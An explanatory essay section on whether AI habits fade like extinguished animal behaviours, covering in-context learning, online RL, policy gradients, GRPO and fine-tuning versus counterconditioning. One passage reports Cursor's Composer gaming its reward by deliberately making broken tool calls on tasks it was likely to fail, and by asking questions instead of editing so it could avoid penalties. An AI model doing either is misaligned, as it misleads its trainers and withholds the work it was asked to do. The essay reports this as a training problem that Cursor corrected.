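A network's training schedule could still affect how long it persists with a failing strategy after its weights are frozen. Suppose the network's input during training showed whether reading neighbouring files had helped, and it helped about one time in four. The finished weights might encode that low success rate, and the network would then continue through several useless searches in a row because such runs were normal in training. This seems to be the best case for applying the animal analogy to a deployed model. It requires input that includes signs of success and failure, and training tasks in which a strategy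 sometimes stopped working. Coding agents may often meet the first condition, because error messages and test results appear in the text they read, even when the numerical reward doesn't.

Any change of this kind lasts only as long as the context. Wang and colleagues reset the network's internal state at the start of each episode, so it started with no preference learned from the last one. A coding agent that has stopped reading extra files by the end of a long session will presumably read them again in the next session, because the weights that produced the habit never changed.

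An agent with frozen weights can retain what it learns by writing notes to a memory that it reads later. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of how models adapt to change without new training, lists several systems that store summaries of their experience, reusable skills or written reflections on what went wrong. It warns that old reflections can become stale. An agent might note that reading other files wastes time, which could be correct for one project but cause mistakes in the next. The habit would then persist in the notes.

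### Language models when the rules change

Wang and colleagues trained their networks specifically to learn from rewards. Large language models mostly haven't been trained so directly for this, but they can still learn from rewards to some extent. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a numerical score after each response, then asked it to try again with all of its previous responses and scores in view. The responses improved as this record grew. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, found similar learning on classification tasks in models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, though the process could be unstable. The models were also poor at drawing conclusions from their errors, which could make extinction much harder, since errors are all a model has to learn from there.

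Several researchers have tested what language models do when a rule changes without warning. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) showed models one of four nonsense words at a time and had them answer "left" or "right". Correct answers earned 5 or 25 dollars and wrong ones earned nothing. The correct answers for all four words reversed together at unannounced points. A model that inferred the shared reversal could get the next word right after a single mistake, while one that learned about each word separately would have to relearn all four.

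Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful if the model did better than chance on the trial after its first mistake. In successful sessions, the models' accuracy was near zero when the rule changed and about 80 percent one trial later. People in successful sessions recovered to over 90 percent. The models' figures overstate how adaptable they were, because they cover only sessions with a quick recovery. Only 16.2 percent of sessions with the original open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were successful. Across all their sessions, those models were right 45 percent of the time on the trial after the first mistake, slightly worse than guessing.

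Larger models adapted quickly more often, as did models that Zeng and Wang had fine-tuned on other sequences from the same kind of task. Fine-tuning raised the share of successful sessions from 16.2 to 76.1 percent. This fits what Wang and colleagues found in much smaller networks, which learned from training on a family of changing tasks to adapt without further training.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a test closer to real use. Language models worked as scheduling assistants with three groups of tools that could all do the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session, and the only sign of a change was that calls to the old tools began to fail. Ye also ran branches of the same sessions without the later changes, to separate the effect of a change from the model's usual behaviour.

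The models varied widely. In one condition, the change after turn 40 moved the working tools to a group that had never worked before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then did not try the working group on 57 percent of turns, compared with 39 percent for MiMo-V2.5, 34 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 13 percent for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek tended towards extremes, putting nearly all its calls into the working group in some runs and staying with a group that had stopped working or had not yet worked in others.

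Ye's main measure of accuracy is the share of a model's tool calls that went to the working group after each change, multiplied across the changes. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14, mostly because it called other tools along with the working ones, rather than because it kept to the tools that had worked before. It spread its calls in much the same way when nothing had changed. Because it usually included the working tools, it still finished most of its tasks.

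Ye gave the models an extra instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose sharply to 0.86 and DeepSeek's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini (0.25 to 0.32) improved little. A developer who dislikes a deployed model's habit may therefore be able to stop it with a sentence of instructions, without changing the weights, at least in more capable models.

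The instruction worked so well partly because Ye's tools were predictable. A tool from the working group always succeeded when a model used it properly, and tools from the other groups never did, so one failure was strong evidence that something had changed. If tools worked only a quarter of the time, switching after every failure would be a poor rule. Ye suggests making reliability random in future work, which would bring the test much closer to partial reinforcement.

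*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used occasional rewards but never stopped them. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model played a bandit with two arms, X and Y, that each gave a reward about a quarter of the time. The models almost always started with X, and an early win made them more likely to stay with it. With one group of settings, Gemini chose X 61 percent of the time on average, with a spread of 44 percentage points between runs, compared with 18 for people. This large spread suggests that many runs stuck almost entirely to one arm. Doing so didn't reduce the models' expected rewards, since the arms were equally good, but it shows that a few occasional rewards can be enough to establish a strong preference in context.

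Two other studies found signs of persistence, though both are hard to interpret. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a card-sorting test where the sorting rule changes without notice, a language model made more errors by sticking to an old rule than errors of other kinds. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a player can hardly know the rule has changed before making a mistake. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a bandit task whose payoffs reversed once. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the previously better arm, and in some of its 32 runs it didn't adapt at all. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals, so training on such tasks doesn't guarantee adaptation.

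All of these tests leave out the comparison that matters most here. An experimenter would do two sets of runs with the same frozen model, rewarding it in context nearly every time in the first set and only a quarter of the time in the second, and then stop the rewards in both. A model that reasoned as in the table would give up after about two failures in the first set and sixteen in the second. A model that merely averaged its results would give up later in the first set than in the second.

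The survey of in-context reinforcement learning proposes controls for experiments like this, including running the model with no memory, with only its last few steps, with its full history, and with the current rule stated outright. If the habit persisted equally under all of these, its cause would probably be in the weights.

### Models that keep learning after release

According to Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, modern AI models are typically trained for one long period and then used with frozen weights. But some companies now retrain their models on user behavior often enough to blur the line between training and deployment.

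Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. They say most other providers released a new model only every few months.

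Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Suppose users accept a type of suggestion half the time. It then earns 0.25 on average, and training encourages it. If they stop accepting it altogether, it earns −0.25 each time, and training pushes the model towards showing nothing. Here a habit can fade because of what happens in deployment, unlike in Gwern's first network. But even this live training isn't quite the extinction procedure, because it penalizes rejected suggestions, whereas Skinner's rat only went without its pellet.

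Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that does longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each version's weights are still fixed while people use it, and the learning happens between versions.

The method also created unwanted habits. Cursor at first threw out any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score by making a broken call, and it began doing so deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting those calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing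 would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. In both cases Cursor trained against the habit rather than waiting for it to fade.

Researchers in continual learning, who study how networks can keep learning new tasks, have mainly dealt with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose their ability at old tasks as they learn new ones. Durstewitz and colleagues describe remedies that include penalising large changes to the weights, freezing part of the network, and mixing examples of old tasks into the new training. These could all help an unwanted habit survive. For instance, if the old examples include tasks in which reading extra files earned a reward, replaying them would reward the habit again. Another method regularly resets a few little-used parts of the network so that it stays able to learn, and this seems less likely to protect old habits.

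A habit can also pass from one model to its replacement. If a company trains a new model to imitate transcripts of the old one at work, and the old model read five files before every small repair, the new model may learn to do the same. This depends on how often the habit appears in the transcripts and whether the company filters it out, not on whether the habit was useful or how regularly it was once rewarded. Each round of retraining can teach the habit again, though an observer who saw it in three successive models might think it had persisted through two rounds of retraining.

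## What training does when a reward stops

Now suppose that the weights can change and training continues, but reading the neighbouring files is no longer rewarded. This is the closest a network comes to Skinner's jammed dispenser. Some learning rules weaken the habit a little after each unrewarded attempt, while others leave it unchanged. The outcome also depends on whether another behaviour is still rewarded, because many rules can weaken a habit only by strengthening something else.

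### Rules that learn values

Some learners estimate how much reward a cue or an action leads to, and act on the estimate. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of animal conditioning, updates the estimate *V* after each trial:

new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward on that trial, α is the learning rate, and *r* − *V* is the prediction error. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* points out that *V* changes only when the error isn't zero, so learning depends on unexpected reward, not reward as such. If two cues that each predict a full reward appear together and only one reward follows, both cues lose strength.

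When the reward stops, *r* is 0 and each trial multiplies *V* by 1 − α. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the learner stops responding once *V* drops below 0.1. If the habit was always rewarded, *V* starts at 1 and the learner stops after 22 trials. If it was rewarded half the time, *V* starts at about 0.5 and the learner stops after 16. Animals usually do the reverse, and persist longer when a habit was rewarded only some of the time.

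Different learning rates can narrow the gap. The model allows faster learning on rewarded trials than on unrewarded ones, a possibility that *The fate of redundant cues* examined in rats. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the half-rewarded habit would settle near 0.75 and last 20 trials, still fewer than the always-rewarded habit's 22. The order can't reverse, because the learner retains only *V* and both habits decay by the same rule, so whichever starts higher stays higher. To reproduce the animal effect, a learner has to retain something else as well. For example, Gershman and colleagues describe a model by Redish and colleagues that also tracked the time since its last reward.

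Temporal difference learning extends the same idea to sequences of steps. Its error, as de Font Reaulx writes it, is *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), where *s* is the current situation and *s*′ is the next one. Reading files comes early in a repair and the reward comes at the end, so the value of reading starts to fall only after the value of the later steps has fallen. Early steps therefore last longer than late ones, but constant reward still produces more persistence than partial reward. In a two-step task with the same learning rate and threshold, the value of the first step takes 38 attempts to reach the threshold from 1, its value under constant reward, and 29 from 0.5, its value under partial reward.

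"Falls to zero" can also be misleading. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* shows that part of an association survives extinction if the model also represents the surroundings. Suppose a tone has a value of 1 and an unfamiliar room has a value of 0. Each unrewarded trial in that room lowers both values equally until they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The learner no longer responds in that room, but the tone has kept half its value.

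### Policy gradients without a baseline

Developers of language models mostly use policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of outputs directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the network makes *N* attempts. For each one the algorithm works out *S*, the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely, and multiplies it by the reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting update:

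update = (1/*N*) × (*r*₁*S*₁ + *r*₂*S*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*S*ₙ)

If every reward is zero, the update is zero too, although an optimizer with momentum would keep moving the weights for a few steps because it averages in earlier updates. The network could read five files before fixing each typo for another million attempts, with the learning rule still running, and the habit would be as strong as before. Cursor's score of −0.25 for a rejected suggestion is a punishment under this rule because it lowers the probability of that suggestion, but a reward of zero is not.

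The habit can still become less likely if training rewards a different behavior. The probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of the quick repair lowers that of the slow one.

### Policy gradients with a baseline

Most practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward. The difference is the advantage, and its sign decides whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, write out the rule for a simple choice between actions. Each action has a preference, a number that the policy converts into a probability. After each choice, every preference changes by

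learning rate × (*R* − *b*) × (*chosen* − *probability*)

where *R* is the reward, *b* is the baseline, and *chosen* is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others.

A missing reward now has an effect. If the habit always earned 1, the baseline is about 1 when the reward stops, and the first advantage is about −1. If the habit earned 1 half the time, the baseline is about 0.5 and the first advantage averages −0.5. The first update therefore pushes harder against the constantly rewarded habit, which looks like the beginnings of a partial reinforcement extinction effect.

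But the constantly rewarded habit also has a higher probability when the reward stops. Suppose two actions start out equally likely and one is never rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the average update at each step, 500 steps bring the other action to a probability of about 98.9 percent if it is always rewarded and about 97.7 percent if it is rewarded half the time.

The push also has no consistent direction. Suppose the policy picks the habit 99 percent of the time, no action is rewarded any more, and the baseline is still 1. When the policy picks the habit, the habit's preference falls by 0.01 times the learning rate. When it picks the alternative, the alternative becomes less likely and the habit's preference rises by 0.99 times the learning rate. The rise is 99 times as large as the fall but happens 1/99 as often, so they cancel on average. Garg and colleagues prove that if all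 the actions a policy takes earn the same reward, the expected update is zero, whatever the baseline.

The baseline is also learned, so it falls towards zero when the rewards stop. Suppose it shrinks by a tenth after each attempt and the policy picks the habit every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit's probability falls from 99 percent to about 98.98 percent if it used to earn a reward every time, or 98.99 percent if it earned one half the time. Once the baseline reaches zero, further unrewarded attempts don't change the probability.

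An outdated baseline makes learning more erratic. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that a low baseline makes an agent commit to whatever it has been doing, while a high one makes it "second-guess itself". According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), this effect may matter more than reducing noise in the updates, which is the usual reason for having a baseline. A baseline left over from a time of plentiful reward is too high once the reward stops, so for a while each action the policy takes becomes less likely. A single run could drift away from the habit or back towards it, depending on which actions it happened to sample.

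Garg and colleagues' alternative rule instead changes only the preference for the action taken, by the learning rate times (*R* − *b*). If no action is rewarded and the baseline is too high, the average update lowers each preference in proportion to how often the policy takes that action. The preference for the most frequent action therefore falls fastest, and the policy moves towards equal probabilities.

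Under this rule, partial reward can make a habit last longer. The habits at 98.9 and 97.7 percent start with baselines of 1 and 0.5, which shrink by a tenth per attempt. Using average updates and a learning rate of 0.1, the habits fall to about 97 and 96 percent, so the constantly rewarded one is still stronger. With a learning rate of 0.5, they fall to about 67 and 84 percent, so the partially rewarded one lasts longer. The order can reverse because this learner retains both a preference and an expectation of reward. This is a real exception, but Garg and colleagues proposed the rule as a departure from the standard one, to help policies escape bad habits.

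### When another action pays

In many real training runs, the habit would stop being rewarded while another behavior still was. For example, a scorer might give nothing for slow repairs and full marks for quick ones. Training would then consistently push the model away from the habit, but the push can be very weak.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that under the standard rule an action's preference changes, on average, at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The preference for a better action therefore grows slowly when the policy rarely selects it. If the quick repair has a probability of 1 percent and earns 1 while the habit earns 0, its advantage is 0.99 and its preference grows at a rate of 0.0099. At 50 percent, the rate would be 0.25.

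By the same formula, the half-rewarded habit again fades sooner than the always-rewarded one. The always-rewarded habit would need about 500 steps to fall from 98.9 percent to 50 percent, as many as it took to learn, while the half-rewarded habit would need about 250 to fall from 97.7 percent.

With more than two options, the behavior that replaces the old one may not be the best. Mei and Osband simulated three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from a policy that chose them 1, 5 and 94 percent of the time. By their formula, the preference for the second action at first grows more than four times as fast as the preference for the best one, because the policy tries it more often. The standard rule took over 7,000 iterations to escape from an inferior choice. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a similar test in which a policy with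 a bad starting point stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million iterations. A network that is no longer rewarded for reading five files might therefore switch to reading three, if it sometimes does that already, long before it learns to read none.

These simulations use a separate preference for each action. In a large network, many behaviours share the same weights, so training one behaviour can change another, and the exact step counts from the simulations won't apply.

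### Comparing answers within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common method for training language models on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics and coding. It doesn't learn a baseline. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the others:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

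Suppose a model makes four attempts at a repair task. In three, it reads all the neighbouring files first and scores 0. In the fourth, it fixes the typo straight away and scores 1. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The three slow attempts each get an advantage of −0.58 and the quick one gets +1.73, so training moves the policy towards quick repairs.

If all four answers score 0, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, for or against any of the answers. The advantages are also zero when every answer scores 1, so GRPO treats a behavior that has stopped being rewarded on every answer in the group the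 same as one that is always rewarded.

The method can also fail to strengthen or weaken a habit while rewards are still arriving. If sixteen answers all begin by reading the same files and half go on to pass the tests, eight get an advantage of +1 and eight get −1. The pushes on the shared opening cancel, apart from adjustments for things like answer length. Whether half the answers or nearly all of them earn a reward makes little difference to a habit that appears in every answer.

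GRPO therefore needs at least one answer that lacks the habit and scores better. If the policy shows the habit in 99 percent of its answers and the answers are sampled independently, the chance that all sixteen show it is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent.

| How often the policy uses the habit | Groups of 8 with no alternative | Groups of 16 with no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 97% | 78% | 61% |
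| 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Groups that contain an alternative are rare, and waiting for one is the slow part. When such a group occurs, the alternative gets a large boost. One success among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1.73 for one among four.

### How often whole groups fail

Researchers have measured how often every answer in a group fails, but mostly on mathematics problems that are too hard for the model, not on habits that are no longer rewarded. The update is the same in both cases because the algorithm uses only the rewards, which are all zero.

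Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics using groups of sixteen answers. Nearly 45 percent of groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35 percent still contained none at the end. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, gave models 32 attempts at each problem in a training set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 46.6 percent of the problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model never solved 25.8 percent.

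*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model got only 0.08 percent of its answers right, so there was a 99.4 percent chance that all eight answers in a group would be wrong. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 18.3 percent and made about 80 percent of groups useful for training. A developer might break a habit the same way, by instructing the model to make quick repairs so that some appear in the groups.

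Groups in which every answer fails seem to hold back learning, but they are not the only obstacle. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every answer failed and how well one GRPO variant did relative to another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the training steps in which each problem produced a usable mix of scores. Problems that models were slow to learn averaged 2.14 such steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. But the model also improved slowly on the 22 percent of slow problems that had at least as many usable steps as the average learnable problem.

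A single success doesn't always teach the right thing either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that when models were trained on one problem at a time, hard problems sometimes made them much worse overall. In one case, a model gave the correct answer to a geometry problem without reasoning, and the scorer rewarded it. If the first quick repair to earn a reward is a lucky guess, training will strengthen guessing.

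### Adding a signal to failed groups

Several methods try to avoid wasting these groups, and they would affect an unrewarded habit very differently. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys some of them. DAPO replaces groups that have identical scores with newly sampled ones. GRESO tries to predict which prompts will give identical scores and skips them to save computation. Both would tend to drop from training the tasks on which the habit was no longer rewarded, leaving the habit unchanged on those tasks.

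Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, keep the failed groups and add an imaginary perfect answer when calculating the mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight failures, each answer then gets an advantage of about −0.35. If a better answer exists but didn't appear in the group, moving probability away from the failures makes it more likely. If no answer would have earned anything, the equal penalties cancel on average, just as they do with an outdated baseline. On a set of hard competition problems, their model solved 60 percent within 256 attempts, compared with 53 percent for ordinary GRPO. They also warn against giving every failed answer a fixed penalty of −1, which could make training collapse in their experiments.

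Feng and colleagues make the penalty for a wrong answer depend on the model's confidence in it. For a question with a single correct answer, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 gets an adjusted score of −1, while one with a probability of 0.1 gets about −0.11. When every answer in a group is wrong, the most likely wrong answer therefore becomes less likely relative to the others. This is closer to extinction than ordinary GRPO is, since a dominant habit can weaken even when nothing in the group earns a reward. But the penalty grows with the habit's current probability, and the method does not track how regularly the habit was rewarded in the past.

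Other methods supply a successful answer. Guo and colleagues revise the model's own failed attempts until some of them reach the right answer. They tested this on the problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had never solved. Ordinary GRPO with groups of eight lowered the model's average score across four benchmarks from 16.1 to 14.7 percent, while adding the revised answers raised it to 18.1 percent. Doubling the group size to sixteen without revised answers did nearly as well, at 17.7 percent. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) has a stronger model write the missing answers whenever a whole group fails, and trains the weaker model to imitate them. In that case, the reward has stopped and the developers are also training a replacement.

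### Forces that act without reward

Training usually includes other pressures on the weights, and these can continue when the reward contributes nothing.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Nan and colleagues used a learning rate of one in a million. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, a common choice, 100,000 steps at that rate would shrink the weights by only about 0.1 percent. Weight decay also acts on the weights behind the model's useful skills in the same way as those behind habits that are no longer rewarded.

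An entropy bonus adds a little to the training objective when the policy spreads its choices more evenly, which encourages it to try different actions. While a habit earns rewards, training settles where the effects of the reward and the bonus balance. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* uses a bonus weight of 0.2 in one simulation. In a choice between a habit and an alternative that never earns a reward, that weight would hold an always-rewarded habit at about 99.3 percent of choices and a half-rewarded one at about 92.4 percent. If the rewards stop, only the bonus remains, and both habits drift towards 50 percent.

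Here the habit does decline once reward stops, even if nothing else is rewarded. But the half-rewarded habit starts at a lower probability than the constantly rewarded one and at first fades about five times as fast. The bonus depends only on the current probabilities, so the constantly rewarded habit remains more probable throughout the decline.

Developers also often penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the network from before this stage of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* notes that when all the scores in a group are the same, this penalty dominates the update. The penalty helps to preserve a habit that the copy already had, but pulls the policy away from one that developed later. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Feng and colleagues did.

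### Reward is not an input to the policy

None of these rules, in their usual form, lets the network respond to a missing reward as Amsel's and Capaldi's theories require. In those theories, frustration or the memory of a failure becomes a cue for responding.

A policy normally gets no such cue. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, an essay on how reinforcement learning works, explains that the reward goes into the calculation that changes the weights and never reaches the model itself. It compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and then breeding only from those that do. The descendants will sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar point by calling reward a "cognition-updater" that strengthens whatever heuristics were active at the time.

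When a network starts a new repair task, its input contains the bug report and the code but not the score from the previous task, so it can't learn to read more files specifically after an unrewarded attempt. Capaldi's theory depends on a rewarded trial coming after an unrewarded one, and with GRPO there may be no such sequence. The sixteen answers in a group come from the same prompt and the same weights, and their order has no effect on the update.

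Some methods train a network to predict rewards, and that network may share weights with the policy. The shared network could then represent how much reward to expect, which is part of what the frustration theory requires. The actual score is still available only after the attempt ends, and only the learning rule uses it. The weights change as a result, but the policy receives no input indicating that a missing reward caused the change.

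Designers can give a model its reward as input, as a reader of *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* points out, although the usual methods don't. Coding agents also see their test results. If an agent reads more files after a failed test, and its next attempt passes and earns a reward, training strengthens the whole sequence, including the decision to keep reading after a failure. The failed test could then become a cue to persist, much as frustration does in Amsel's account.

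This depends on the failure coming before a success in the same episode. It also concerns failing tests, which are different from missing rewards. If the developers stop rewarding slow repairs but leave the tests unchanged, the agent still reads five files, fixes the typo and sees every test pass. The learning rule now receives a zero, but the agent's input is the same as before.

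## Fine-tuning compared with counterconditioning

Critics of the extinction analogy are right that fine-tuning isn't extinction. They compare it to counterconditioning, but another method that animal trainers use to replace a behaviour is usually a closer match. The choice of comparison matters because rewarding a behaviour only some of the time might make it resistant to one procedure but not to the others.

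### Four ways to get rid of a behaviour

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food whenever a light comes on. In extinction, the light still comes on, but pressing no longer earns food. In punishment, each press brings something unpleasant, such as a shock. Experimenters often keep rewarding presses with food so that the shock is the only change. In differential reinforcement of an alternative, pressing earns nothing, but another response to the same light, such as pulling a chain, earns food.

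Counterconditioning changes what the cue predicts. In the usual design, an experimenter pairs a tone with a shock and later with food, or in the reverse order (Keller, Hennings and Dunsmoor, 2019, *Behavioral and neural processes in counterconditioning*). The food comes regardless of what the animal does. To countercondition the lever-pressing rat, an experimenter would follow the light with a shock whether or not the rat pressed.

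### What each training method does to the old answer

The table pairs six ways of training a network with their closest counterparts in animal experiments. The "old answer" is the one that shows the unwanted habit.

| Training method | What happens to the old answer | Nearest animal procedure | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating corrected answers | It loses probability to the correction | Differential reinforcement of an alternative | The network never has to try the alternative itself |
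| Rewarding a better answer | It scores lower than the alternative | Differential reinforcement of an alternative | The score is not an input to the network |
| Penalising the old answer | It scores below the average | Punishment | Only differences between scores count |
| Preference optimisation | It loses ground to a preferred answer | Differential reinforcement, with some punishment | The network may have written neither answer |
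| Gradient-ascent unlearning | Training lowers its probability directly | Punishment | Nothing follows the answer |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | It doesn't appear, and nor does its prompt | None | There is no old cue or response |

Fine-tuning that rewards a better answer is most like an experiment in which pressing a lever earns an animal nothing and pulling a chain earns it food. In fine-tuning, a slow repair might earn 0 and a quick one 1. The term "counterconditioning" fits less well, because it would mean giving every answer to a prompt the same bad score. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores, so counterconditioning in the strict sense would have no effect on it. It would, however, lower the predictions of a network that learns to predict how much reward a prompt leads to.

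Depending on the learning rule, a penalty may have the same effect as a missing reward, even though it resembles punishment. GRPO gives the same advantages whether slow repairs score 0 and a quick one scores 1, or slow repairs score −1 and the quick one scores 0, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant added to every score. A rat, by contrast, would notice the difference between going without a pellet and getting a shock.

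In imitation, developers write the quick repair themselves and train the network to make it more likely. Learning is much faster because the network doesn't have to produce the repair first. When there are only two actions to choose from, imitation raises the preference for the demonstrated action at a rate equal to one minus its current probability. If the network makes a quick repair 1 percent of the time, that rate is 0.99, a hundred times the rate when developers only reward the quick repairs that happen to occur. A rat trainer has no equivalent method. The closest would be moving the rat's paw to the chain, but the rat would still have to learn from the food that followed.

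Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The most common version, direct preference optimisation, widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities relative to the gap in a copy of the model from before this training. The strength of each update depends on how far the gap has widened since training began. At the start, updates are therefore equally strong against a habit the network shows 99 percent of the time and one it shows 60 percent of the time, although the stronger habit has to be reduced by more. Because training depends only on the gap, both answers can become less likely, with the lost probability going to an unintended third answer.

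Gradient-ascent unlearning trains a model on examples of the unwanted answer to make that answer less likely. The push against the answer equals one minus its probability, so it grows from 0.01 when the probability is 99 percent to 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 1 percent. The push continues after the answer has nearly disappeared, which is one reason the method can damage the model's other abilities. Punishment in animals, by contrast, tends to limit itself, since a rat that stops pressing the lever gets no more shocks.

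Fine-tuning on unrelated data might, for example, teach the model to write poems. This training includes no bug reports or repairs, so it never pairs the old answer with any outcome. The habit may still change because the two tasks share weights, but this is more like forgetting than like any conditioning procedure.

These rules also show whether a history of partial reward would make a habit harder to train away. In the two-action example, the always-rewarded habit starts at about 98.9 percent and the half-rewarded one at about 97.7 percent. The table shows how many steps each method takes to bring each habit down to 50 percent at the same learning rate of 0.1.

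| Later training | Always-rewarded habit | Half-rewarded habit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the alternative | About 500 steps | About 250 steps |
| Gradient ascent on the habit | About 470 steps | About 230 steps |
| Imitating the alternative | About 27 steps | About 24 steps |

The habit that was rewarded half the time disappears first under all three rules. The difference is nearly zero under imitation, because imitation makes large updates whatever the starting point. A real network with shared weights would take a different number of steps, but nothing in these rules makes an irregularly rewarded habit last longer.

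### Whether counterconditioning lasts longer than extinction

The evidence is mixed on whether counterconditioning, which trains a replacement response, lasts better in animals than extinction does. If it did, that would be some reason to expect the effects of fine-tuning to last too. Keller and colleagues view counterconditioning, like extinction, as interfering with the original response without erasing it, and they consider it unclear which works better.

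The best evidence against counterconditioning comes from a rat study, *Counterconditioned fear responses exhibit greater renewal than extinguished fear responses*. Holmes, Leung and Westbrook taught rats to fear a cue by pairing it with shocks in one chamber. In a second chamber, they then presented the cue alone to some rats and with sugar water to others. Fear fell in both groups, and it was lower in the rats that got sugar water. But back in the original chamber, those rats froze more than the others.

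Holmes and colleagues tested whether the sugar had made the two chambers seem more different. They gave each rat two frightening cues and paired only one with sugar, so that every rat had the same experience of each chamber. The counterconditioned cue still produced more freezing when the rats returned. In a third experiment, they moved the rats to a chamber with the same history of sugar and shocks as the treatment chamber. The counterconditioned cue caused less fear than the extinguished cue in the treatment chamber and more fear outside it.

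One explanation they consider is that sugar makes the cue's new meaning easier to tell apart from the old one, which helps preserve the old one. This resembles Gershman and colleagues' idea that a sudden change leads an animal to start a new memory and leave the previous one intact.

Other rat experiments have found the opposite. In *Amygdala-ventral striatum circuit activation decreases long-term fear*, one group had four extinction sessions, while another had two extinction sessions and then two in which the frightening tone also predicted a reward. Testing continued for nearly two months. Wirz, Houtekamer and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, cite such rodent work as evidence that adding reward can reduce the return of fear.

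In studies of people, counterconditioning has mostly worked better than extinction, at least when tested a day later. In *The effects of aversive-to-appetitive counterconditioning on implicit and explicit fear memory*, volunteers learned to expect shocks with pictures of animals and tools. The experimenters then showed one category without shocks and paired the other with something pleasant. The next day, the volunteers' skin responses, a measure of arousal, were smaller for the counterconditioned category.

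Wirz and colleagues tested extinction in one group of 24 people and counterconditioning in another. In both groups, shocks first followed half of the pictures in one category. The extinction group then saw pictures from that category without shocks. The counterconditioning group did too, but could also win 50 cents each time they responded quickly to one. A day later, the extinction group's pupils again widened more for the category previously paired with shocks, but the counterconditioning group's did not.

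That result is weaker than it sounds. The main comparison used only about 15 people per group because of missing data, and skin responses did not differ between the groups. Unannounced shocks failed to bring the fear back in either group, so the test couldn't show which treatment better prevented its return. A reviewer of *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* pointed out that the statistics behind the main claim were the weakest in the paper.

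Wirz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which counterconditioning reduced the return of learned food-allergy associations in a new context. So the idea that it holds up well over time but badly when the surroundings change can't be the whole explanation.

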